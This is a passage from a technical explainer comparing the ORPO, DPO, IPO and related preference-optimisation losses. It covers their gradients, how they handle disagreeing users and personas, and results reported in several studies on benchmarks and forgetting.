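−δ × [ ∇log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x)) ]

where δ = 1 / (1 + OR). Like the weight in DPO, δ shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer. In the example it is 0.35, and the factors 1/(1 − P) are 1.82 for the chosen answer and 1.43 for the rejected one. The penalty therefore pulls the chosen answer up with a strength of 0.63 and pushes the rejected one down with a strength of 0.49. Multiplying by lambda reduces these to 0.063 and 0.049. The SFT term then adds a pull of 1 on the chosen answer. The total pull is 1.063 against a push of 0.049, so the push is about 5% as strong. At this setting, ORPO is mostly imitation.

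The published account of this gradient has two errors. Hong and colleagues omit the leading minus sign in their main text and from the first line of their appendix derivation onwards. Training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss, so without the sign their formula would train the model to prefer the rejected answer. Their training curves move in the right direction, so the omission probably affects only the written derivation. Gorbatovski and colleagues include the sign in their version.

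The factor 1/(1 − P) amplifies the gradient when P is high, rising from 1.1 at a P of 0.1 to 10 at a P of 0.9. The text's other error is to say that it does so when P is low. This matters for persona data in which the rejected answers are the model's own usual output, because a model tends to assign a high P to its own text. If the rejected answer in the example had a P of 0.9, the push would rise to about 79% of the pull, even with lambda at 0.1. The 5% figure is for a pair that the model already ranks correctly and in which neither answer has a very high P.

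Length also matters, because averaging divides each answer's gradient among its tokens. For a user who prefers detail, the chosen answer might have 200 tokens and the rejected one 20. If the averages are still −0.8 and −1.2, the push on each rejected token is about half as strong as the pull on each chosen token, although the push on the whole rejected answer is still 5% of the pull on the whole chosen one.

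### What lambda changes

The blunt and cheerful explanations from the discussion of DPO show how lambda affects the result. The table covers the same four policies, with an assumed length of 50 tokens for each answer. The DPO losses are the ones calculated earlier with a beta of 0.1.

| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Averages per token | ORPO penalty | ORPO loss, lambda 0.1 | ORPO loss, lambda 1 | DPO loss |
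|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −35 (start) | −0.80, −0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 0.69 |
| −38, −39 | −0.76, −0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 0.44 |
| −43, −45 | −0.86, −0.90 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| −39, −36 | −0.78, −0.72 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.53 | 0.60 |

DPO has its lowest loss at −43 and −45, where both answers have become less likely. At a lambda of 0.1, ORPO's loss for that policy is higher than for the untrained model, because the SFT term rises as the chosen answer becomes less likely. At a lambda of 1, the policy's loss is lower than the untrained model's. For this pair, the two losses are equal at a lambda of about 0.45. At both 0.1 and 1, ORPO has its lowest loss at −38 and −39, which is the policy a developer would want.

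Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at three values of lambda. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely and the margin between them widened. The SFT term therefore protects against likelihood displacement only while lambda is small. Alfano and colleagues write that this term prevents probability from moving away from the preference data, but this claim is too strong for a lambda of 1.

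The result at 0.1 also fits poorly with the motivation for the method. Hong and colleagues wanted to stop SFT from making rejected answers more likely, but at 0.1, the value they used for their strongest models, the penalty did not make those answers less likely.

"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" compares lambdas of 0.1 and 1.0 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades by category. The model trained with the higher lambda scored worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, and better on humanities, STEM explanations and roleplay. The paper suggests that a large lambda makes the model adapt too closely to the style of the chosen answers, which helps with open-ended writing and hurts on questions with one correct answer. A persona needs close adaptation to style, so a higher lambda than the usual 0.1 is worth trying. The evidence is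 weak, however, because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category.

### Odds or probabilities

A simpler penalty would use the ratio of the two values of P instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected answers too severely while the model is still learning the task through SFT. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, treated them as values of P, and compared the logs of the two ratios. The log odds ratios were more widely spread, with a theoretical standard deviation of 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the log probability ratios. A given difference in P produces a larger log odds ratio, so the loss becomes small before P for the rejected answer has fallen as far as it would with the probability ratio.

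In the worked pair, for example, reducing the penalty to 0.13 requires a log ratio of 2. If the chosen answer stays at −0.8, the rejected answer must fall from −1.2 to −2.8 with a probability ratio, but only to −2.3 with an odds ratio.

The advantage depends on P being fairly large. With average log probabilities of −3.0 and −3.4, the log odds ratio is 0.42 and the log probability ratio is 0.40, so the choice between them hardly matters. The odds have an effect in ORPO only because it averages over tokens. Without averaging, P for a long answer would be so small that 1 − P would be practically 1, and the two ratios would be practically equal. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 also widens its spread to the same standard deviation, without using odds.

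Hong and colleagues tested this by training one model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, using the same settings. With the probability ratio, the rejected answers' average log-probability quickly dropped below −4, which is a geometric mean probability of less than 0.02 per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports the prediction about suppression, but the evidence is a single pair of runs, and Hong and colleagues did not compare the text the two models wrote. The result also does not count against DPO, because DPO divides by the reference model's probabilities and normally follows a separate SFT stage.

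Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the closest comparison of output quality, testing ORPO's penalty against SimPO. SimPO also averages over tokens and uses no reference model, but it compares probabilities instead of odds, with a multiplier and a required margin. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and ORPO won 20.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using odds therefore brought no visible benefit after SFT. The case for odds in training that combines SFT and preferences in one stage, the setting Hong and colleagues intended, still rests on their two runs.

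### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT, DPO and PPO on three sizes of OPT, a family of models from 2022. They scored the answers with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often ORPO's answer scored higher than DPO's.

| Model | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
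| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO lost to DPO at the smallest model size, roughly tied with it at the middle size and beat it at the largest. Against SFT, it won between 69% and 84% of comparisons at every size. Hong and colleagues concluded that ORPO's advantage over DPO grows with scale. However, three sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend, and the largest is very small by current standards.

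*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* evaluates larger models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with stored ones. The stored answers come from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 in version 1.0 and from GPT-4 in version 2.0. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 71.8% on version 1.0 after ORPO, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 48.4% after SFT alone. On version 2.0, the scores were 6.4%, 0.8% and 0.1% respectively.

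The difference is large, but the training differed in more than the loss function. SFT ran for one epoch (one pass through the data) and DPO for up to three more, while ORPO ran for up to ten, with the best checkpoint chosen by evaluation loss. DPO's beta stayed at 0.1 throughout. Hong and colleagues state that ORPO needs no special settings beyond the learning rate and number of epochs, but they used a different lambda for each model: 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral.

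The matching comparison for Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, gives no measured difference between ORPO and DPO. ORPO scored 81.3% on AlpacaEval 1.0, but the SFT and DPO models produced outputs that could not be evaluated. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. A fault in the baselines' training seems at least as likely, given that Tulu 2, a public DPO model that Chen and colleagues examined, is a fine-tuned Llama-2.

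In the headline result, Mistral trained with ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same base. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the gap could be due to chance. Zephyr had also gone through SFT on a different dataset, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the loss. The results did show in 2024 that a single training stage could produce a competitive chat model.

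Hong and colleagues also measured diversity by sampling five answers to each of 160 prompts and comparing their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. For Phi-2, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, so ORPO's answers varied less. The average similarity between answers to different prompts was lower with ORPO, at 0.52 compared with 0.60 for DPO, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a sign that ORPO's answers were more specific to each instruction. The Llama-2 results show the same pattern, but the DPO model in that comparison appears to be the one whose outputs could not be evaluated.

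*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) later found the reverse. It sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 texts from Llama-3.1-8B and measured their diversity, where a higher score means more varied summaries. ORPO scored 0.32, DPO 0.24 and SFT 0.46. The task, model and embeddings all differ from those used in 2024, so low diversity does not seem to be a fixed property of either loss. Low diversity is also not clearly a fault in a persona, because similar answers to one prompt may reflect a consistent character or a few stock phrases, and the similarity score cannot distinguish them.

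### Computing cost

For each pair, ORPO needs two forward passes, one per answer, while DPO needs four because the reference model processes both answers too. Hong and colleagues therefore describe ORPO as halving the number of forward passes. Total computation falls by less, since both methods also need two backward passes to calculate the gradient, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one. On that estimate, a DPO step takes as much computation as eight forward passes and an ORPO step as much as six, a reduction of a quarter. If the developer computes the reference log-probabilities once in advance, the difference nearly disappears over several epochs.

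ORPO also avoids storing a second copy of the model in memory, which would take about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. LoRA already avoids that copy, so for the many persona projects that use LoRA, ORPO's practical advantage is that it needs one training stage instead of two.

Training for more epochs can cancel ORPO's saving in forward passes. Ten epochs of ORPO, as in the OPT and Phi-2 experiments, require 20 forward passes per pair, while one epoch of SFT and three of DPO require 13. The Mistral model needed only one epoch of ORPO, or two forward passes per pair.

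### Later comparisons on general tasks

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful test of the one-stage design. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, searching over learning rates for each arrangement and over lambda for the one-stage version. They allowed one-stage training two epochs to match the budget of SFT plus a preference stage. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

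| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full ORPO loss from the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then the odds-ratio penalty alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO as Hong and colleagues designed it scored well below DPO. Its odds-ratio penalty alone, applied after a separate SFT stage, did about as well as DPO. The improvement came from removing the SFT term from the preference stage. Adding a separate SFT stage but keeping the full loss did no better than the one-stage version.

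Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the term was redundant. They rewrote the penalty as

−log P(y_w | x) − log(1 − P(y_l | x)) + log[ P(y_w | x)(1 − P(y_l | x)) + P(y_l | x)(1 − P(y_w | x)) ]

The first part of the penalty is already the SFT loss, so ORPO's separate SFT term adds a second copy. The gradient of the worked pair suggests that this copy shifts most of the update back to imitating the chosen answer. With the penalty alone, the push away from the rejected answer is 79% as strong as the pull towards the chosen one. Adding the SFT term with a lambda of 1, the best value in their search, reduces this to 30%.

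Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log odds ratio by an adjustable setting that works like the beta in DPO. Tuning it raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by a further 3.5 points in a larger experiment, where SFT used a separate dataset. In that experiment, ORPO won 20.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 19.0%, with overlapping margins of error. On mathematics, ORPO averaged 29.7% and DPO 30.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and both averaged 32.8% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between odds ratios and reference-model ratios is secondary. But DPO did better than ORPO when the SFT stage had only 1–5% of its usual data, roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples. This may matter for personas with little data.

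These results make "ORPO" ambiguous in a comparison. It can refer to the original one-stage loss, the full loss after SFT, or the penalty alone after SFT, and the choice shifted the AlpacaEval score by about 10 points. A persona study that reports a weak ORPO baseline has to specify which version it used before readers can conclude much about odds ratios.

Karouzos and colleagues offer further evidence that the full loss behaves much like SFT. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. DPO and ORPO each followed an SFT stage. In one condition, the training data were human preferences between Reddit summaries. In the other, the chosen answers were news summaries by a larger teacher model and the rejected answers were the dataset's original summaries. A language model judged each summary against a human-written one.

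| Training data | Method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, Reddit | SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| | ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries, news | SFT | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| | ORPO | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| | DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

ORPO finished within 1.4 points of SFT in both conditions. DPO was far ahead with human preferences, presumably because it made more use of the contrast between the answers. When the chosen answers were excellent, imitating them was enough, and DPO's lead disappeared. If this carries over to personas, ORPO should do well when the chosen answers are good examples of the character, and DPO should do better than ORPO when they are only the better of two mediocre attempts.

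Imitation can also protect what a model has learned. In the same study, Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned another model, OLMo-3-7B, on a teacher's safe answers to harmful requests. An automatic filter passed 95.6% of its answers on a category of harm that the human-labelled data did not cover. Adding DPO on the teacher's data lowered this to 63.1%, while the ORPO model's pass rate stayed above 95%. DPO caused no similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect depends on the model.

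In a classification study, by contrast, results varied widely with the preference loss. Arcan (2026), in *From Baselines to Preferences*, used DPO, ORPO and a related method, KTO, with LoRA and QLoRA to assign mental-health labels to interview transcripts. Balancing the classes in the training data was decisive for some of these methods but not for others. Arcan concludes that the choice of method matters more than simply adding a preference stage.

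Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion on school mathematics, where none of the 19 alternatives significantly beat DPO. ORPO had the highest average of all 20 methods, at 53.9%, and its results varied less between runs than DPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points against 2.3. SFT scored a similar 54.4% in a related experiment, although it imitated reference solutions while ORPO learned from the model's own attempts.

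The ranking of the methods might change with model size. Li tested ORPO only at 1.5 billion parameters. At that size, SimPO, which like ORPO has no reference model, was the worst offline method in the main experiment, with 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters it was the best, with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%.

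## What the two objectives do when people disagree

When users give conflicting labels, DPO and ORPO have very different optimal policies. For an example that can be solved by hand, suppose a pooled dataset has one prompt and two possible single-token answers, A and B, in different styles. Of the users, 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

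### A 60/40 split

Write p for the policy's probability of A, which leaves 1 − p for B, and z for the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO margin of A over B is beta × z. The average loss over the dataset is

−0.6 × log σ(beta × z) − 0.4 × log σ(−beta × z)

This is lowest when σ(beta × z) = 0.6, which means that the predicted share of choices for A matches the observed share. It follows that beta × z = log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5, and the odds are

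p / (1 − p) = 1.5^(1/beta)

At a beta of 0.1, the odds of the policy producing A are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it produces A 98% of the time. It reproduces the 60/40 split only at a beta of 1. RLHF with a reward model that fitted these labels exactly would have the same optimum, so the amplification comes from the shared objective and its small beta.

For ORPO, P is simply the answer's probability, because each answer has one token. The odds of A are p / (1 − p) and the odds of B are the inverse, so the log odds ratio is 2z. The average loss is

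−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p) + lambda × [ −0.6 × log σ(2z) − 0.4 × log σ(−2z) ]

The imitation part alone is lowest at p = 0.6. The penalty alone is lowest when σ(2z) = 0.6, which gives odds of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, or p ≈ 0.55. Both parts are convex in z, so their sum is lowest somewhere between p ≈ 0.55 and p = 0.6 for any lambda.

| Policy | A-users who get A | B-users who get B | All users who get their style |
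|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| ORPO, lambda 0.1 | 59% | 41% | 52% |
| ORPO, lambda 1 | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| A model told who is asking | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPO satisfies more people overall but almost never gives the minority the style they prefer. ORPO treats the two groups more evenly, but everyone gets the wrong style about half the time. Without information about the user, the two groups' success rates always add up to 100%, so no loss function can satisfy both. ORPO's balance also depends on random sampling, because at a temperature of zero the model always writes its most likely answer, which is A under either method.

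The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can represent any value of p. It also assumes one-token answers, which matters more for ORPO. Suppose instead that each style has many possible wordings of 50 tokens, with a P of about 0.5, and that training changes only how often the policy picks each style. DPO's odds remain 58 to 1, because the wording terms cancel against the reference model. ORPO's penalty, however, averages the style choice over 50 tokens, so the choice barely affects the penalty, which keeps pushing the policy towards the majority. A rough calculation then puts A at about 62% for a lambda of 0.1 and 78% for a lambda of 1. ORPO stays closer than DPO to the observed split, but the range of 55% to 60% applies only to the toy case.

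### What pooled labels leave out

The same dataset could have come from one undecided user who picks A 60% of the time. A developer would want to treat that user very differently from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise comparisons alone are not enough.

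Pooled labels also hide how strongly each group prefers one answer to another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) takes the average reward across user types as the natural target for a single policy, and proves that no method can learn this target from anonymous preference pairs. With enough pooled data, DPO instead ranks answers by their Borda count, relative to the reference model. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset.

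In their summarisation example, one user type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The average rewards are 1.33 for short, 1 for medium and 1.33 for long, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Given these rewards, a beta of 0.1 and a uniform reference model, DPO would make the medium summary only about 1.14 times as likely as either alternative, but a policy that maximised the average reward under the same KL penalty would make the short and long summaries each 28 times as likely as the medium one.

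The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects when they modelled a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans on electric cars. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the mix of alternatives moved it out of first place. A developer who adds more bland answers to a pooled persona dataset could change which persona ranks highest, even if no user's preferences change.

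It helps to know who labelled each pair. If each pair comes with a second pair from the same annotator, a correction to the DPO loss brings it closer to the average reward. If every user type labels every pair, a loss that reaches the right policy exists, but Shirali and colleagues prove that any such loss can use only the pairs on which all types agree. They conclude that using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which gives up the simplicity of DPO.

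Another approach is to train a separate policy for each type of user, inferring the hidden types during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that do this and compares the approach to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner or personalised system.

### When one persona's labels never conflict

Separating the data by persona removes the disagreement but can leave the DPO loss with no finite optimum. If every label favours A, the loss in the toy case is −log σ(beta × z), which keeps falling as z rises. Wills and colleagues give the general rule that the ideal margin is the log-odds of the label, which is infinite when the labels are unanimous.

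Beta then affects how quickly the policy drifts but not where it ends up. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, which means a log-odds change of 46 at a beta of 0.1 and 9.2 at a beta of 0.5. In both cases a lower loss requires a larger change, and the optimum is to write A every time, so the policy keeps drifting until training ends.

In most persona datasets, each pair usually appears once with one label, even when the user is inconsistent. The concise user picks the short answer 88% of the time, but a large network can fit every recorded choice individually, including the 12% where the user picked the longer answer.

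In the toy case, the persona calls for writing A every time. With real answers, the loss rewards an ever larger gap between two particular texts, and widening it can damage the rest of the model's writing. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes part of the risk to the lack of a reward model, which helps regularise training in RLHF. A separately trained reward model usually gives finite scores, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them.

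Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. They begin with a general objective that maximises some function of the probability that an answer beats a comparison answer, minus a KL penalty with weight tau. If the function is the log-odds, the Bradley–Terry model leads back to DPO, and a probability of 1 becomes an infinite reward. IPO uses the probability itself, which can never exceed 1. Chen and colleagues write the resulting loss for one pair as

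( log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2 × tau) )²

IPO's loss is zero when the log-probability gap has moved by 1/(2 × tau), and it rises if the gap moves further. With unanimous labels and a tau of 0.1, the target is a change of 5, so the toy policy stops at odds of 148 to 1. With the 60/40 split, the opposing labels partly cancel and the best change is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which gives A a probability of 73%, compared with 98% under DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that the original IPO work included a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The comparison of separately trained models covers IPO's results on real persona data.

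A fixed target can also stop training too early. In the worked pair of blunt and cheerful answers, the reference model favours the cheerful one by a gap of 5. At a tau of 0.1, training that meets the IPO target exactly leaves the two answers equally likely, so the blunt user needs a smaller tau. For the pair with a gap of 60, tau would have to be below 0.0083. Published formulas also scale the target differently. The version in Raheja and Pochhi's survey gives a target twice as large for the same tau, so a tau copied from one codebase may not suit another.

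*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the more basic objection that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself. In the worked pair, log-probabilities of −37.5 for both answers meet the target exactly, but so do log-probabilities of −50. IPO therefore limits the gap without preventing likelihood displacement.

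ORPO has no finite optimum in the unanimous toy case either, because both parts of its loss keep falling as p approaches 1. But its gradient with respect to z shrinks much sooner than DPO's. When A reaches odds of 58 to 1, ORPO's gradient is 3% of its starting value at a lambda of 0.1, while DPO's is still 80% at a beta of 0.1. If the persona's chosen answers vary in wording, ORPO's imitation term is lowest when the policy reproduces that variety. However, this term ties the policy only to the persona's data, so too many epochs can still lead the policy to memorise a small dataset.

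### Learning many values at once

A single model may also need to learn many traits that do not conflict, such as being risk-averse, agreeable and interested in art. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies how much data DPO needs for this. It uses Anthropic's persona dataset, which consists of statements that someone with a given trait would or would not make. The prompt asks whether the model would say a statement, and the chosen answer is in effect yes or no. For a risk-averse persona, the chosen answer is yes to "I prefer to play it safe" and no to a statement about enjoying large risks.

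The theory represents each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer. Each of K values has a cluster of matching statements and a cluster of opposing ones, with Q training statements in each. The two clusters lie in opposite directions from a centre shared by all the values, and the directions for different values are at right angles. Answers are one token long, no two values use the same pair of answers, and training changes only the final layer. Training stops early, while the implicit reward margins are still at most log 3. The error rate is one minus reward accuracy on new statements.

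Under further conditions on the embeddings, Im and Li prove with high probability that

error rate ≤ 2 × K × Q² × e^(−Q/45)

The bound grows in proportion to K and, once Q is large, shrinks exponentially with Q, so the number of statements needed per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. Keeping the bound at 5% takes about 760 statements per cluster for one value, 880 for ten and 990 for a hundred. The total still rises from about 1,500 statements for one value to about 200,000 for a hundred, because every value needs its own data.

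These figures show how the requirement scales but are not a practical guide. The experiments used about 450 training statements per cluster. At that size, the bound on the error rate for a single value is 18, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also holds only with "high probability", and in the simplified form of the theorem in the main text, the stated probability for ten values rises above zero only when each cluster has roughly 160,000 statements.

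Im and Li checked the assumed geometry in Llama-3.1-8B. Embeddings for different personas were very similar, but once the shared component was subtracted they were nearly at right angles, as the theory requires. The spread within each persona was larger than the theorem's conditions allow, with an average squared distance from the persona's mean of 0.227 against a limit of about 0.005. The shared question format also suggests that every persona used the same yes and no, which would break the assumption of distinct answer pairs.

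They then trained models with DPO on randomly selected sets of personas. With more personas, the reward margins grew more slowly over the same number of training steps. The table shows the error rates on held-out statements after full fine-tuning.

| Personas trained together | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

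Test error is close to linear in the number of personas, with an R² of 0.95 for Mistral, 0.99 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. This agrees with the bound, in which K is a multiplier. But each fit uses only a handful of points, and the personas changed along with their number. The single persona was belief in rule utilitarianism, while the set of eight included political conservatism, support for gun rights and a desire to be more creative. Some personas may be harder to learn than others. Im and Li also kept the amount of data per persona fixed, so they did not test the prediction that the required amount grows logarithmically.

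The experiments covered diverse traits but no disagreement, because each statement had one correct label and the model learned all the traits as a single combined character. They do not show that DPO can serve both a conservative and a progressive user with the same weights.

They also show little about free text. A model that says yes to "I prefer to play it safe" has learned to recognise a cautious statement, but to give cautious investment advice unprompted across several paragraphs, the trait must influence hundreds of token choices. High reward accuracy doesn't guarantee even the yes, because it measures only change from the reference model. Im and Li extend their equations to longer answers but derive no guarantee for them, because each token's reward depends on many interacting terms. The yes/no task is a reasonable check of whether training has registered a trait, but not of whether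 the trait appears in conversation.

### Pooled and personalised models compared

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much pooling users' preferences hurts performance when users disagree. It compares eight methods on three datasets, mostly by training reward models based on LLaMA-2-7B. The pooled method uses the Bradley–Terry loss that DPO adapts, so its difficulties with conflicting labels should carry over to DPO, but the study does not show what a DPO-trained policy would write.

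P-SOUPS is Jang and colleagues' synthetic dataset of deliberately opposed preferences. TL;DR contains human judgements of Reddit summaries from the five most active annotators. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. The table shows the degree of disagreement in each dataset, then each method's accuracy on held-out pairs after training on the largest training sets.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
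|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| One pooled model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| One model with a user ID in the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Shared model with a learned vector for each user | 86% | 68% | 88% |

On P-SOUPS, the pooled model did no better than chance, and increasing the data from 1,000 to 50,000 samples did not help. The 60/40 derivation predicts this, because an even split has a log-odds of zero and gives the model nothing to learn. The separate models reached 74% with 1,000 samples. With the same amount of data, the shared model with learned user vectors reached 55%, so it needed more data before it could benefit from similarities between users.

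The poor result for user IDs limits the claim that a model can serve everyone if it is told who is asking. An arbitrary ID contains no information about the user's tastes, so the model has to learn what the ID means from the preference pairs, and in these experiments it largely failed to. A written description of the persona gives the model more information about those tastes.

The gains were smallest on TL;DR, the only dataset with human labels, where separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to low disagreement. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which makes their preferences easier to learn than a real person's. The 31-point advantage of separate models on P-SOUPS is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

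Averages also hide poor results for unusual users. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's choices 35% of the time, worse than guessing, while a separate model for this user reached 71%. The shared model with learned vectors had the best average but reached only 57% for this user. For two users closer to the majority, the pooled model did slightly better than their separate models, presumably because it had more relevant data.

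New users pose a further problem because they have few pairs to train on. Group Preference Optimisation trains a small added module to infer a user's tastes from examples. With 100 pairs from each new user, it reached 85% on Personal-LLM, matching separate models trained on the full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model further on the same pairs gave only 73%.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of up to 20% in general abilities. They fine-tuned an existing reward model and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers safe and correctly reasoned answers. Before fine-tuning, it scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. Separate models for the P-SOUPS users averaged 82% and 77%. The pooled model fell further, to 70% and 58%, and the same order held on Personal-LLM. Training one model on contradictory labels did more harm than training a model for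 each user, so personalisation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the damage. On TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing on either measure.

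## One model per preference: the two methods side by side

Training a separate model for each preference removes the contradictory labels, so any difference between DPO and ORPO must come from the methods or from how researchers ran them. *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in this way on ten preferences. It also measures forgetting, which its own method, Base-Anchored Preference Optimization (BAPO), is meant to reduce.

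### The experiment

Every model started from Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter chat model already trained with SFT and DPO for general helpfulness and safety. For each method and preference, Lee and colleagues trained a rank-32 QLoRA adapter for one epoch, with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−5 and eight pairs per update. Each run took about ten hours.

Six of the preferences concern style and come from Jang and colleagues' P-Soups dataset: elementary-school or PhD level, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. The other four are subject areas from the Domain Specific Preference dataset (DSP): academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Each DSP prompt has five answers, one for each domain and an ordinary one. The training pairs for the literature model compare the literary answer with each of the other four, so 13,000 prompts yield 52,000 pairs. The style datasets have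 47,000 to 49,000 pairs each, from 10,000 prompts.

Lee and colleagues held out at least 2,000 pairs per preference for testing but do not say whether they kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same split. Each prompt appears in several pairs, so if they split the pairs at random, nearly every test pair shares its chosen answer with a training pair, and a model could score well by memorising that answer.

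The table gives average scores in percent. PIQA tests physical common sense, while ARC-Challenge and Science QA test school science. The honesty and harmlessness scores come from a set of short multiple-choice comparisons.

| | Before training | DPO | ORPO | IPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, styles | – | 93.2 | 84.6 | 89.6 | 97.8 |
| Reward accuracy, domains | – | 87.1 | 79.2 | 86.2 | 97.0 |
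| PIQA, styles | 78.0 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 78.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, styles | 81.9 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 51.2 | 82.5 |
| Science QA, styles | 79.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 52.2 | 81.0 |
| Honesty, styles | 80.3 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 68.0 | 80.6 |
| Harmlessness, styles | 89.7 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

DPO's reward accuracy was 8.6 points higher than ORPO's on styles and 7.9 points higher on domains. Differences between the individual preferences are too small to explain these gaps. DPO also kept nearly all of the starting model's knowledge, while ORPO lost 10 to 11 points on each of the three question sets in the table. The two methods had similar honesty scores. On that test, which has only 61 questions, the DPO models answered about 2.6 fewer questions correctly than the starting model, and the ORPO models about 3.3 fewer.

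IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed to stop DPO from overfitting, did far worse. After training on the domain preferences, it scored 50.9% on PIQA, where each question has two options, and 19.8% on ARC-Challenge, where nearly all have four, which is about as well as guessing would do. Yet its reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same preferences was 86.2%, less than a point below DPO's, so a model can evidently still rank pairs accurately after losing the ability to answer simple questions. The squared loss probably needed a different learning rate or target from the ones Lee and colleagues used.

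This weakens the comparison between DPO and ORPO too, because Lee and colleagues measured success on the target preference only by reward accuracy. They print a few sample answers, but no judge compared the DPO and ORPO models' answers. Their results therefore do not establish which method produces the more convincing friendly or literary model.

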